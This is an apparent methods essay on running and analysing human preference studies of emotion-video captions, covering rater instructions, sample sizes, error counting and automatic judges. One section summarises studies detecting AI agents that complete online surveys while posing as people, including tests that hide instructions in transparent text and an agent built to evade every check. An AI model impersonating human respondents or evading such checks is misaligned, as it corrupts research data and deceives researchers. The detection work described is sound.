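Examples can make an abstract rule easier to follow, but raters may also pick up unintended patterns from them. In one of their three examples, Sun and colleagues show workers two responses that describe a cat asleep on a couch. They label the first as having fewer hallucinations, but in the explanation below the label they point out that it misstates where the cat's paws are, and they call the second factual. A worker who trusted the label would learn to reward the response with the error.

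If the explanation is right and the label is a mistake, the second response is better in all three examples, and workers could infer that it usually is. Pesaran zadeh and colleagues instead gave a sample reason for preferring Response A, which was that Response B gets the colour of a hat wrong. They shuffled the order of the responses, so even if the sample made workers favour A, neither model would have gained an unfair advantage.

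An example about a hat may also lead raters to look for wrong colours and pay less attention to other errors, such as an invented sound. This is a guess, because neither team reports comparing workers who saw the examples with workers who did not. A research team could test the effect of caption order in a pilot study by giving half the raters examples in which the first caption wins and the other half the same examples with the captions swapped.

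Until someone does, it makes sense to balance the examples. The first caption should be the better one as often as the second, and the shorter as often as the longer. At least one example should have a confident caption that is wrong, and the errors should include an invented sound as well as visual ones. The clips in the examples should not appear in the study.

### A model instruction sheet

The sheet below is for raters who compare two captions of an emotional clip. It covers false statements, cues and emotion, in that order, so that raters check the facts before they have a favourite. If different raters answer each question, each group needs only the lines for its question.

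| Instruction to the rater | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| Watch the clip with the sound on. Before you read the captions, write down in a word or two what the person is feeling. | Raters form their own view before a caption suggests one. |
| Check what each caption says about the face, then the body, the sounds and the setting. Replay the clip as often as you like. | Even trained annotators miss fine details, and a fixed order makes it harder to skip any. |
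| "Left" and "right" mean the left and right of the screen, unless the caption is clearly using the person's own left or right. | Cen and colleagues found that people easily confuse the two. |
| **False statements:** Which caption gets more details wrong? Count small details too, but not the emotion or anything left out. You can answer that both have the same number, or that neither has any. | Raters who look only for major errors will ignore small invented cues. Separate answers for the two kinds of tie show whether the captions are equally good or equally bad. |
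| Copy out each false detail and write what the clip shows instead. | Someone can check the detail against the clip, even if only one rater noticed it. |
| If the clip doesn't show whether a detail is true, write "can't tell" and don't count it. | Raters don't have to guess about cases like the liquid on the garage floor. |
| **Cues:** Which caption best explains the feeling using only things you can see or hear? Answer "neither" if both rely on something that isn't there. | An invented cue may suit the emotion better than a real one. |
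| **Emotion:** Which caption comes closest to the feeling you wrote down? It doesn't matter where in the caption the feeling appears. | A caption should not win just because it names the emotion in its first sentence. |
| A caption can sound certain and be wrong, or sound unsure and be right. Don't choose one because it is longer or better written. | Crowdworkers missed more errors in assertive answers, and students tended to prefer longer captions. |

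The last line, which warns raters about confident tone, is the least certain to work, because people may not be able to ignore tone even when they know about its effect. Researchers can test the warning in a pilot study by planting errors in confident and hesitant captions. Half the raters get the full sheet, half get it without the warning, and the researchers compare how many planted errors each group finds in each type of caption. They should choose the version that helps raters find more errors without adding many false alarms, even if it lowers agreement. It may well do so at first, because when most raters overlook an invented frown, the first to spot it disagrees with the rest.

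## Recruiting raters and deciding how many judgments are needed

Good instructions help only if raters are willing to follow them and can understand the clips. A study also needs enough raters and clips for its result to hold with different ones. With 40 raters, Chaubey and colleagues could show that people preferred AVERE's descriptions of emotion, but not that AVERE hallucinates less than its closest competitors.

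### Crowdworkers, students and experts

Crowdworkers are quick to recruit, usually have no connection with the researchers, and can cost very little. Graham, Awad and Smeaton (2017), in *Evaluation of Automatic Video Captioning Using Direct Assessment*, had workers on MTurk (Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks) rate captions of six-second videos from five captioning systems. The researchers paid 99 cents for every 100 captions, so the evaluation cost only $110. Watching 100 of these videos takes ten minutes, so a worker could earn at most about $6 an hour.

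Recent studies pay more. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, paid $1.25 for a five-minute survey, or $15 an hour. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), which surveyed lay people, law students and lawyers, paid its lay participants about $12 an hour. At $12 an hour, one comparison of image captions costs 47 cents before the platform's fee if it takes 142 seconds, the average in CapArena.

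Students are easier to train because researchers can meet them and answer their questions. But students from the researchers' own lab, like the annotators for EmoPrefer-Data, may not be independent. A lab member who had seen AVERE's output would recognize its captions by their opening words. A team testing its own model should therefore find raters outside its lab.

Experts cost the most, and it isn't clear who counts as an expert on other people's emotions. A film professional notices camera movements better than most people but has no special authority on whether a woman is angry or anxious. Ordinary viewers are arguably the right judges of emotion, as long as there are enough of them. Finding false statements mostly takes patience and practice, so a small trained group may do it better than a large crowd.

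Researchers can ask a crowd about emotion and a trained group about false statements. They can also give both groups the same 50 clips to find out how many errors the crowd misses.

A trial run can reveal problems with the task, whoever the raters are. Annotators scoring video captions for *Cockatiel* (Qin, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found a single overall score confusing. The researchers replaced it with separate questions about objects, their features, their actions, camera movement and background, and ran several rounds of trials and inspections.

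### Language, culture and sound

The speech in the EMER clips is Chinese, so the best raters for them would be Chinese speakers who read English well. It should be feasible to find some on Prolific, which records workers' first language and country of birth and has about 168,000 active workers in the US, UK and Canada (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, 2026). English subtitles are easier to arrange, but they let raters follow a clip without listening to it, and a translation may seem angrier or calmer than the speaker.

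Raters' culture also matters when captions describe emotions. In a 2002 meta-analysis, Hillary Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady found that people recognize emotions more accurately in members of their own national, ethnic or regional group. If Chinese and British raters prefer different models' captions, researchers should report the two results separately, because an average would describe neither group. The problem is smaller for false statements, since raters from any culture can see whether a woman is crying.

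Raters also have to understand the captions. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Litman, who found that apparent bots were often people in other countries who spoke little English and answered surveys for money. Someone like this could watch a clip but might not know what "furrowed brows" are. A short reading test using a caption like those in the study would identify these raters.

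To check that raters can hear the clips, the survey can play a spoken word before the first one and ask them to type it. Raters may still turn the sound off afterwards, so a few later clips should include a question they can answer only by listening, such as whether the speaker's voice rises. Researchers can also plant a caption that mentions sobbing when nobody sobs, to see whether raters notice the error.

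### Screening tests and careless raters

Graham and colleagues tested whether their workers were reading the captions. They damaged human-written captions by replacing a few words in the middle of each with words from another video's caption. In a caption of 9 to 15 words, for example, they replaced four. Each worker scored at least ten pairs of intact and damaged captions, hidden among the others. Workers passed if they scored the damaged captions significantly lower than the intact ones (p < 0.05).

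Of the 90 workers, 72 passed. Someone scoring at random would have had roughly a one in twenty chance of passing. The researchers also showed workers some captions twice, and none of those who had passed gave the repeats significantly different scores.

Words from another video are a good test of whether raters are reading, but they are often easier to notice than a planted hallucination that fits the scene, such as tears on a sad face.

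The number of checks also matters. Suppose that in each check, the rater must pick which of two captions contains a planted error. If passing requires three correct answers out of three, a rater who guesses passes 12.5% of the time, and a careful rater who is right 90% of the time passes only 73% of the time. With ten checks and a pass mark of eight, the guesser passes about 5% of the time and the careful rater 93%.

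Some careless raters leave a pattern in their answers. If the captions in each pair are equally good and appear in random order, a rater has about a 1 in 500 chance of picking the same side ten times in a row. Always picking the longest caption is harder to interpret because the longest may be the best, so researchers can include a few pairs in which the longer caption is clearly wrong. Some careless raters also answer too quickly. At 240 words a minute, the six captions for the smiling woman take about 100 seconds to read, so someone who answers in 15 seconds can't have read them all.

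Researchers should set the rules for excluding raters before seeing the votes. Otherwise they could choose rules that favour their model, even unintentionally. They should also report how many people each rule removed. *Generative Gap Filling* reports these counts for its lay sample. Of 501 completed surveys, the researchers removed two duplicates and 34 from people who had failed an attention check, which left 465.

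### AI agents and chatbot answers

Online studies now also risk having an AI agent complete a whole survey without a person, or a person ask a chatbot for some of the answers. Ordinary attention checks, such as an instruction to select a particular option, do little to detect either. Xu and Malkin point out that language models pass these checks, arguably more reliably than people do.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for checks that do work. They gave a survey with 12 tests to 211 people in person, to several AI agents and to between 76 and 205 respondents from each of seven online platforms. Five tests caught many of the agents and hardly any of the people:

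- One looked for typing that was too fast or too even, or for unusual patterns of pasting.
- One asked for abilities that AI models have and people lack.
- Two hid instructions in transparent text, which software can read but people can't see.
- The last was reCAPTCHA, a tool that estimates from a visitor's behaviour whether the visitor is human.

Every commercial agent with simple instructions failed at least one of the five. The table shows how many respondents from each source did.

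| Source of respondents | Failed at least one test |
|---|---:|
| In person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

The result for Prolific, which Chaubey and colleagues used, did not differ significantly from the result for people tested in person. Some failures on every platform probably came from people who pasted text or looked up answers. MTurk is becoming less relevant for new studies because it stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

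An expert who knew all the tests built an agent that none of them caught, but each survey took it 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to earn $1. That expense is a weak defence in the long run, since AI keeps getting cheaper. Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to vary their tests so that nobody can prepare for them.

A larger study, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), found even fewer agents. Andrew Gordon and colleagues recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and detected agents in 11–16% of responses on MTurk and in 1% or fewer on the other platforms. The flagged responses looked more like those of scripted bots than of language models.

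Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded this study, employs two of its authors and has not let outsiders examine the detection tool. Zhang and colleagues' independent results make the low figure for Prolific more credible, though their failure rate for MTurk was much higher. Gordon and colleagues also found that differences between types of platform in the quality of people's answers mattered several times more than agents or chatbot help. Platforms that recruit their own participants did best and, although they charged more, cost the least per usable response.

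Sehgal and colleagues measured how often Prolific workers consult a chatbot during studies by matching the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers, who all used ChatGPT at least weekly, with 712,930 study submissions. Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, it contributed to only 1% of submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of those ChatGPT-assisted submissions. The true rate of chatbot use could be higher, since most of the workers also used other AI services, or lower, since the sample excluded people who rarely use ChatGPT.

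About half of the affected submissions involved choices, ratings or other short fixed answers, which Prolific's detector for AI-written text does not screen. This matters for caption studies because a rater in a hurry can paste the captions into a chatbot and ask which is best without uploading the clip. With only the text, the chatbot will probably favour the cues that best suit the emotion, including invented ones, so a few such raters would reward the errors the study is meant to detect.

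Asking raters not to use AI is easy, but its effect is uncertain. Xu and Malkin found no AI-written answers among 50 Prolific workers whom they had asked, but even without this request, fewer than 10% of Prolific workers gave such answers. On MTurk, where more than 80% of workers did, Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting, and the quality of the answers fell.

Blocking copy and paste would be a particularly bad idea in a study that asks raters to copy false details from the captions. It is better to record what raters paste and look for text that came from neither the captions nor their own typing. Pasting alone is weak evidence that a rater used an LLM, because 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* copied or pasted something on a page with an open question.

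Researchers also need a rule for answers that look AI-written. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowdworkers, and 44 had noticed answers from language models. Of those 44, 57% excluded such answers and 14% kept them without special treatment.

### Three different sample sizes

To draw conclusions about other people and other clips, a study needs many raters and many clips. A large number of judgments is not enough, because 400 judgments could come from 400 people watching one clip, which would measure very precisely what people think of that clip's captions, or from one person watching 400 clips, which would measure one person's taste.

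Judgments from the same rater tend to be alike. A rater who likes captions that name the emotion immediately will probably choose AVERE's again and again, so the tenth choice adds less information than the first. To measure this, suppose each rater makes m judgments, and let ρ be the correlation between two judgments by the same rater. If σ² is the variance of a single judgment, the variance of a rater's average is

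$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{x})=\frac{m\sigma^2+m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2}{m^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

In the middle expression, the first term comes from the individual judgments and the second from their m(m − 1) ordered pairs. The bracketed expression, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is called the design effect. Dividing the number of judgments by it gives the number of independent judgments that would be equally informative.

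Chaubey and colleagues don't report how many clips each rater judged, and the published percentages suggest that the number varied between raters. If each rater judged ten clips, there would be 400 judgments per question. With a ρ of 0.1, the design effect would be 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the 400 judgments would carry about as much information as 210 independent ones.

Giving the same raters more clips helps less and less. If the 40 raters judged 50 clips each, their 2,000 judgments would be equivalent to only about 339 independent ones. With a ρ of 0.1, one rater can't contribute the equivalent of more than ten independent judgments, so 40 raters can't contribute more than 400, however many clips they watch. If 200 raters judged ten clips each, their 2,000 judgments would be equivalent to about 1,050 independent ones.

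Judgments about the same clip are alike too, since everyone sees the same good or bad captions. If all 40 raters saw the same ten clips, and two judgments about one clip also had a correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be

$$1+(10-1)\times 0.1+(40-1)\times 0.1=5.8$$

The 400 judgments would then be worth only about 69.

### Which of AVERE's leads could be chance

A standard error shows how much a result typically varies from one sample to another, and a lead of less than about two standard errors could easily be due to chance. When each judgment is a vote for one model, the standard error of the difference between two models' vote shares is

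$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p_1+p_2-(p_1-p_2)^2}{n}}$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n is the number of independent judgments. The table compares AVERE with the next-best model on each question. The last three columns give the standard error in percentage points for each of the sample sizes above.

| Question | Next-best model | AVERE's lead | n = 400 | n = 210 | n = 69 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
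| Emotion | VITA 1.5 | 43.1 points | 3.5 | 4.8 | 8.3 |
| Cues | Qwen 2.5 Omni | 24.8 points | 3.7 | 5.1 | 9.0 |
| Inconsistency | OLA | 0.9 points | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.9 |

The lead on emotion is more than five standard errors even in the worst case, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The lead on cues is also convincing, though less so if all the raters saw the same ten clips.

The lead on inconsistency is fewer than four votes, about 19 for AVERE against 22 for OLA, which chance could easily produce even if all 400 judgments are independent. One rater contributes ten votes, so excluding that rater could reverse the order. Chatbot use at the rate found by Sehgal and colleagues would affect about four judgments, which is also enough to matter.

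How many judgments would it take to detect such a small lead? Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result if the difference is real. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, the number is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1+p_2-(p_1-p_2)^2\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}\approx 9{,}700$$

These judgments would have to be independent. With a design effect of 1.9, the study would need about 18,400 judgments, or 1,840 raters judging ten clips each. Forty raters could not supply enough however many clips they judged, because their combined judgments would be equivalent to at most 400 independent ones.

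All the inconsistency figures are approximate because that column of vote shares adds up to 110.41%. If raters sometimes ticked two captions, the formula doesn't quite apply. Scaling the column to 100% shrinks the lead to 0.8 points and raises the number of independent judgments needed to about 10,700.

The survey was an inefficient way to compare AVERE with OLA, because only about a tenth of the votes for the most inconsistent caption went to either model. If raters saw only those two models' captions, every judgment would help compare them. Under Luce's rule, raters would call AVERE's caption more inconsistent about 46% of the time, and about 1,000 independent comparisons would be enough to detect the difference. At 47 cents each, these comparisons would cost around $470, plus fees and an allowance for the design effect.

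A team planning a study doesn't have to detect a difference this small. It should decide how large a difference would matter to someone choosing a model and calculate the sample size from that. For example, if one model received 5% of the votes for the worst caption and another received 10%, about 460 independent judgments would be enough to detect the difference. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), Dallas Card and colleagues concluded that human rating studies with the most typical design in language research are too small to detect the slight differences between models that researchers often study.

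### More clips or more raters per clip

With a fixed budget, researchers must choose between showing many clips to a few raters each and showing a few clips to many raters. The table shows how many independent judgments 400 judgments are equivalent to if two judgments about the same clip have a correlation of 0.2. It does not account for correlation between judgments by the same rater.

| Raters per clip | Clips | Equivalent independent judgments |
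|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 400 | 400 |
| 2 | 200 | 333 |
| 5 | 80 | 222 |
| 10 | 40 | 143 |
| 40 | 10 | 45 |

For comparing models overall, more clips are better. EMER has only 332 clips, so once all are used, extra judgments have to come from additional raters on the same clips.

It still helps to have several raters for some clips, because agreement can't be measured with one rater per clip and one person will miss errors that another would report. A study that needs a reliable verdict on each clip, such as the correct ranking of its captions, also needs more raters per clip than a study that only compares models' averages. A reasonable compromise is to use one rater for most clips and several for a random subset, much as CapArena did.

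### Resampling the votes

Researchers who have the raw votes don't need to guess ρ. They can estimate the uncertainty by resampling, also known as bootstrapping:

1. Draw 40 raters at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the judgments of each rater drawn, and recalculate AVERE's lead.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the leads.

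Drawing whole raters preserves the similarity between one person's judgments. Drawing individual judgments would ignore it and make the result look too certain.

Treating submissions from the same worker as independent can greatly overstate precision. Sehgal and colleagues resampled whole workers and estimated that ChatGPT contributed to between 0.72% and 1.32% of submissions. Treating the 712,930 submissions as independent would have given a range of about 0.98% to 1.02%. The range from resampling workers is 13 times as wide, so the design effect is about 170 and the submissions are worth about 4,200 independent ones.

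Resampling raters shows how the result might change with other people, but not with other clips. To see how it might change with other clips, researchers can resample the clips alone or resample raters and clips together, which tends to give a slightly wider range than necessary. Resampling clips doesn't work well with only ten, because so few can't represent the variety of a whole collection.

### Testing several criteria

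The more comparisons a study makes, the more likely it is that at least one will look significant by chance. The *AVERE* survey allows 15 comparisons between AVERE and another model, five on each of three questions. If there were no real differences and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% threshold would be

$$1-0.95^{15}\approx 54\%$$

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 15 comparisons the threshold becomes 0.33%, so a lead has to be about 2.9 standard errors instead of two. AVERE's lead on emotion passes easily. Its lead on cues passes if the votes count as 210 independent judgments but just fails if they count as 69.

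Another option is to name one main comparison, such as AVERE against OLA on false statements, before collecting any votes, and treat the others as exploratory. Researchers can then test the main comparison at the usual significance threshold, but only if they publish their choice in advance.

### Would a second study agree?

The most direct test of a human evaluation is to repeat it with new raters. Graham and colleagues did this for their video captions in 2017. The correlation between the five systems' average scores in the two runs was 0.995, or 0.997 after the researchers adjusted for how harsh or lenient each worker was and how widely their scores varied. They concluded that their method produced "almost perfectly reproducible" rankings.

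A correlation this high is impressive for such a cheap evaluation, but it is easier to reach when the systems differ a lot. In the first run their scores ranged from 37.7 to 66.2 out of 100, and only one pair, at 42.9 and 41.3, was too close to separate. If the second run had swapped those two scores and left the other three unchanged, the correlation would still have been 0.995. The systems also made much cruder errors than current models do, such as describing a video of a crawling baby and a dog as "a man is talking to a car".

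If the *AVERE* survey were repeated, AVERE would almost certainly win on emotion again and EmotionLLaMA would get the most votes for inconsistency. But even if the published shares are exactly right and each repeat collects 400 independent judgments, AVERE would get more votes for inconsistency than OLA in about one repeat in four.

In *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (2023), Anya Belz and colleagues estimated that other researchers could repeat only about 5% of human evaluations in language research using public information, or about 20% with help from the original researchers. When researchers did repeat evaluations, their scores and conclusions often differed from the originals.

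### A reporting checklist

*AVERE* does not report how many clips its survey used or what its raters were told. Reporting the details below would let readers repeat a preference study and judge how far to trust it.

| What to report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The platform, dates and pay, and any connection between raters and researchers | Platforms differ in quality and change over time, and lab members may recognize their own model. |
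| The language of the clips, the raters' first languages and countries, and any subtitles | Raters can't check speech they don't understand. |
| The models' versions, instructions and inputs, and the average length of their captions | A model may do badly because it lacked its usual subtitles, or well because it writes more. |
| The exact questions, instructions and examples, with a screenshot | Small changes in wording can change what the votes measure. |
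| The order of the captions and questions | A fixed order can favour one model. |
| The numbers of raters, clips and judgments, with the range per rater and per clip | Readers can work out the design effect for themselves. |
| How the researchers chose the clips | Hand-picked clips may suit one model. |
| Checks on attention, sound and AI use, with the number of raters who failed each | Readers can see whether the raters watched, listened and answered for themselves. |
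| The rules for excluding raters or clips, when the researchers set them, and the results without any exclusions | A few exclusions can reverse a close result. |
| The number of votes for each model, including ties, skipped questions and multiple answers | Readers can check that the totals add up. |
| Agreement between raters, and the share of planted errors they caught | Raters can agree and still miss the same errors. |
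| The main comparison, the number of other comparisons, and confidence intervals from resampling raters and clips | Readers can tell a real lead from a lucky one. |
| The anonymized votes, with the captions and a list of the clips | Other researchers can repeat the analysis and correct mistakes, such as a column that adds up to 110%. |

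## Checking preferences against error counts and automatic judges

Measuring how often a model hallucinates requires counting the errors in its captions. People take longer to count errors than to vote for the caption they prefer, so researchers often use an automatic judge, a language model that scores or compares captions in place of a person. Researchers can also use error counts and automatic scores to check the results of a preference study. In the *AVERE* study, the raters and the automatic judge disagreed sharply about one of the six models.

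### How to count errors

A claim is the smallest piece of a caption that can be true or false by itself. EmotionLLaMA's caption has the young woman "smiling and laughing while watching a video", which makes three claims: she is smiling, she is laughing, and she is watching a video. Researchers can count errors in five steps:

1. Draw clips at random from the kind of footage the model will describe, and generate a caption for each.
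2. Split each caption into claims, and set aside those about what the person feels. A language model can do the splitting if someone checks that it hasn't dropped or changed anything.
3. Have at least two people mark each claim against the clip as true, false or impossible to tell.
4. Have someone else recheck every claim that anyone marked as false.
5. Calculate the error rates.

Suppose there are N captions, and caption i has n claims that people could check, of which e are false. Three rates are useful:

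$$\text{errors per caption}=\frac{\sum_i e_i}{N},\qquad \text{claim error rate}=\frac{\sum_i e_i}{\sum_i n_i},\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{captions with } e_i\ge 1}{N}$$

In this made-up example, ten raters also choose which of two models' captions they prefer for each of four clips. A real study would need far more clips, but four are enough to show how the results can differ.

| Clip | A: claims | A: false | B: claims | B: false | Votes for A |
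|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 8 of 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 7 of 10 |
| 3 | 11 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 9 of 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 of 10 |
| Total | 40 | 4 | 16 | 2 | 30 of 40 |

Model A wins 75% of the votes, probably because its captions are more detailed. But it averages one error per caption, twice as many as model B, and its hallucination rate is 75% against model B's 50%. Its claim error rate is lower, at 10% against 12.5%, because it makes many more claims per caption.

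The best rate depends on how the captions are used. If a video library publishes them unedited, the hallucination rate shows how many will mislead someone. If an editor corrects them first, errors per caption is a better guide to the editor's workload. The claim error rate should not appear alone, since a model can lower it by adding safe statements such as "a person is visible".

### Marking whole sentences

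Marking whole sentences is quicker, and people don't have to decide exactly where an error begins and ends. *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026) used this method on a large scale to test how well AI models detect hallucinations. Ten models described 2,000 varied images, and five image generators made 5,500 more images from written descriptions. Crowdworkers marked each sentence as correct, incorrect or unknown, and the researchers replaced workers who failed quality checks. Reviewers then checked the marks.

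Of about 104,300 sentences marked correct or incorrect, 16,800 (16%) contained an error. GPT-5 made errors in 6.5% of its sentences, and ShareGPT, an older captioning model, in 26.6%. Unlike vote shares, these two error rates would stay the same if the researchers added a worse model to the comparison.

The share of sentences with errors is lower than the share of captions with errors. If every caption had five sentences and errors were independent, the hallucination rates would be

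$$1-(1-0.065)^5\approx 29\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-(1-0.266)^5\approx 79\%$$

Errors probably cluster in the descriptions of difficult images, which would make the true rates lower than this. Marking sentences also doesn't record how many errors each one contains, since three invented details in a sentence count the same as one.

Workers chose "unknown" for objects too small to make out and for things an image can't show, such as smell or wind. Saito and colleagues left these sentences out. That makes sense for testing detectors, but it makes the captioning models look better, because the error rate doesn't count additions such as a salty breeze. A study of captioning models should also report the share of "unknown" sentences.

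An older project, *RLHF-V* (2023), went further. Yu and colleagues asked annotators to rewrite the hallucinated segments of a model's answers about images instead of ranking whole answers. Rankings are ambiguous when each answer has different strengths and flaws, and they don't identify the words at fault. Training on about 1,400 corrected answers cut the model's hallucination rate by 34.8%. The trained model did better than Sun and colleagues' model, which had learned from 10,000 human preferences, although the two projects also differed in other ways. Another advantage of corrections for caption studies is that researchers can count them.

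### Errors that are on nobody's list

Some methods start from a list of things to check instead of from the caption. *VCap* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one such method to train a captioning model. An automatic judge compares the new caption with a reference description and lists facts the caption leaves out and statements that contradict the reference. It then checks each of these possible problems against the image. If the reference is wrong, the caption is not penalized.

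Checking the image is a clear improvement on comparing two texts, but this method can find an invented detail only if the reference covers the same point. If the reference for the sad man does not mention his hands, nothing in it contradicts a caption that says he is holding a phone. Having people confirm or reject the listed problems would not help, because the phone would not be on the list.

Lu and colleagues provide a formula for how often errors escape. Suppose an image contains N facts, the reference covers m of them at random, and a caption gets k facts wrong. The probability that the reference covers none of the k errors is

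$$\prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{N-m-j}{N-j}$$

If a reference covers 20 of 50 facts at random, a single error goes undetected 60% of the time, and three errors all go undetected 21% of the time. Real references tend to mention what is obvious, so errors about faint cues, such as a slight frown, probably go undetected more often.

The method still produced a captioning model whose captions ranked first for factual correctness in a human evaluation on 500 images. But the automatic scores used in training matched people's preferences on only 61.1% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Scores can therefore be useful for training even if they are too unreliable to replace human raters.

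*PerceptionRubrics* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed checklist for each image. Three AI models wrote and revised descriptions of crowded or text-heavy images. The researchers discarded the images on which the models could not agree, and people verified the descriptions of the other 1,038. An AI model then turned the descriptions into 10,718 short criteria, about ten per image, and people refined them. About four per image are essential facts, and a caption that fails any of these scores zero. The others cover details that AI models often get wrong.

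Giving a caption zero for failing any essential criterion makes sense for images such as financial tables, where one wrong digit can make a description useless. But this rule can give very low scores to fairly accurate models. A model that met each of four essential criteria 90% of the time would still score zero on about 34% of images if its failures were independent. The score is also not a hallucination rate, because leaving out an essential fact has the same effect as getting it wrong, and a caption can meet all ten criteria while inventing a detail that none of them covers.

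To count hallucinations, researchers should therefore start from the claims in the caption. References and checklists are more useful for finding omissions.

### When raters and machine-made answers disagree

Chaubey and colleagues twice asked people to check material that AI models had written. In the larger check, 471 participants answered 5,400 multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o had generated for a test of emotional reasoning. The table shows the share of questions for which most raters chose GPT-4o's answer, and the share for which at least one did.

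| Question | Number | Most raters matched | At least one matched |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| What in the sound shows the emotion? (four options) | 1,200 | 968 | 1,168 |
| What in the picture shows the emotion? (four options) | 1,200 | 1,014 | 1,137 |
| Do the sound and picture show the same emotion? (yes/no) | 1,000 | 458 | 489 |
| Does this sound suggest the emotion? (yes/no) | 1,000 | 806 | 956 |
| Does this visible cue suggest the emotion? (yes/no) | 1,000 | 719 | 845 |
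| Published total | 5,400 | 3,959 | 4,595 |

GPT-4o matched most raters on 73% of the questions overall, but on only 458 of the 1,000 about whether the sound and picture agree, slightly fewer than the 500 expected from coin flips. The rows for "most raters matched" add up to 3,965, six more than the published total, but this makes no practical difference.

Careless rating can't explain this result. If three people guess at random on a yes/no question, at least one of them will match GPT-4o's answer 87.5% of the time. In the study, at least one rater matched it on only 489 of the 1,000 questions. On the other 511, every rater gave the opposite answer.

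The way the researchers produced the answers may explain this. GPT-4o described the sound and the picture separately, then guessed an emotion from each description. The answer was "yes" only if both guesses matched the clip's existing emotion label. In one example from Chaubey and colleagues, a woman has tears in her eyes, and the only sounds are static and someone breathing in. The sound alone gives too little evidence of sadness, so the answer is "no". But a viewer could reasonably answer "yes", because nothing in the sound conflicts with her sadness.

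Even when a question is clear, a mismatch doesn't show who was wrong. Suppose that on yes/no questions GPT-4o is right with probability a and most raters are right with probability b, independently of each other. They match if both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{match})=ab+(1-a)(1-b)$$

The raters and GPT-4o matched on 80.6% of questions about a particular sound. They would match 82% of the time if both were right 90% of the time, if the raters were always right and GPT-4o was right 82% of the time, or if GPT-4o was always right and the raters were right 82% of the time. The observed rate fits all three explanations about equally well.

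When people and the automatic judge disagree, someone who doesn't know which answer came from the judge should watch the clips again to find out which answer is wrong. This person should also check some of the questions on which people and the judge agreed, since both can make the same mistake.

Chaubey and colleagues kept the questions on which most raters agreed with GPT-4o, along with 41 that they corrected by hand. This was a sensible way to remove bad questions, but it also removed clips that people and GPT-4o interpreted differently, so scores on the finished test measure how models do on the clearer cases.

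In the smaller check, 90 participants looked at Gemini's training examples. Most raters agreed that 856 of the 1,000 supposedly hallucinated cues were hallucinated, and that 912 of the 1,000 supposedly correct answers were correct. For 88 of the remaining 144 cues, no rater agreed that the cue was hallucinated. Some of these cues may have been accurate. For example, Gemini may have made up clenched fists for a man whose fists really were clenched, in which case the training penalized a true statement. The raters may also have been wrong, either because they imagined clenched fists to fit an angry man or because they missed that his hands were open.

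### GPT-4o's scores and the raters' votes

The table compares the hallucination scores GPT-4o gave the six models, from 1 (worst) to 10 (best), with the votes for the most inconsistent caption. For EmotionLLaMA, it uses the score for captions written without subtitles.

| Model | GPT-4o score | GPT-4o rank | Votes for most inconsistent | Raters' rank |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AVERE | 6.75 | 1 | 4.67% | 1 |
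| Qwen 2.5 Omni | 6.21 | 2 | 10.13% | 4 |
| VITA 1.5 | 5.70 | 3 | 6.04% | 3 |
| VideoLLaMA 2 | 4.23 | 4 | 15.38% | 5 |
| OLA | 4.22 | 5 | 5.58% | 2 |
| EmotionLLaMA | 2.36 | 6 | 68.61% | 6 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, it is

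$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times 14}{6\times 35}=0.6$$

With subtitles, EmotionLLaMA scored 5.26, which would rank it fourth and lower the correlation to about 0.3. Even a correlation of 0.6 is weak evidence of agreement, because two unrelated rankings of six models would have a correlation at least that high about one time in eight.

Most of the disagreement comes from OLA, which is second best according to the raters but near the bottom according to GPT-4o. Without OLA, the correlation rises to 0.9, or to 0.8 if EmotionLLaMA has subtitles.

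One possible reason is that GPT-4o was given the reference descriptions but not the clips, so it counted true details missing from a reference as hallucinations. OLA's caption for the arguing woman mentions her long brown hair, her sweater and light from a window, none of which is in the reference. A rater could see whether these details were true. But VITA 1.5's captions also describe hair and clothes, and GPT-4o scored them much higher, so this can't be the whole explanation.

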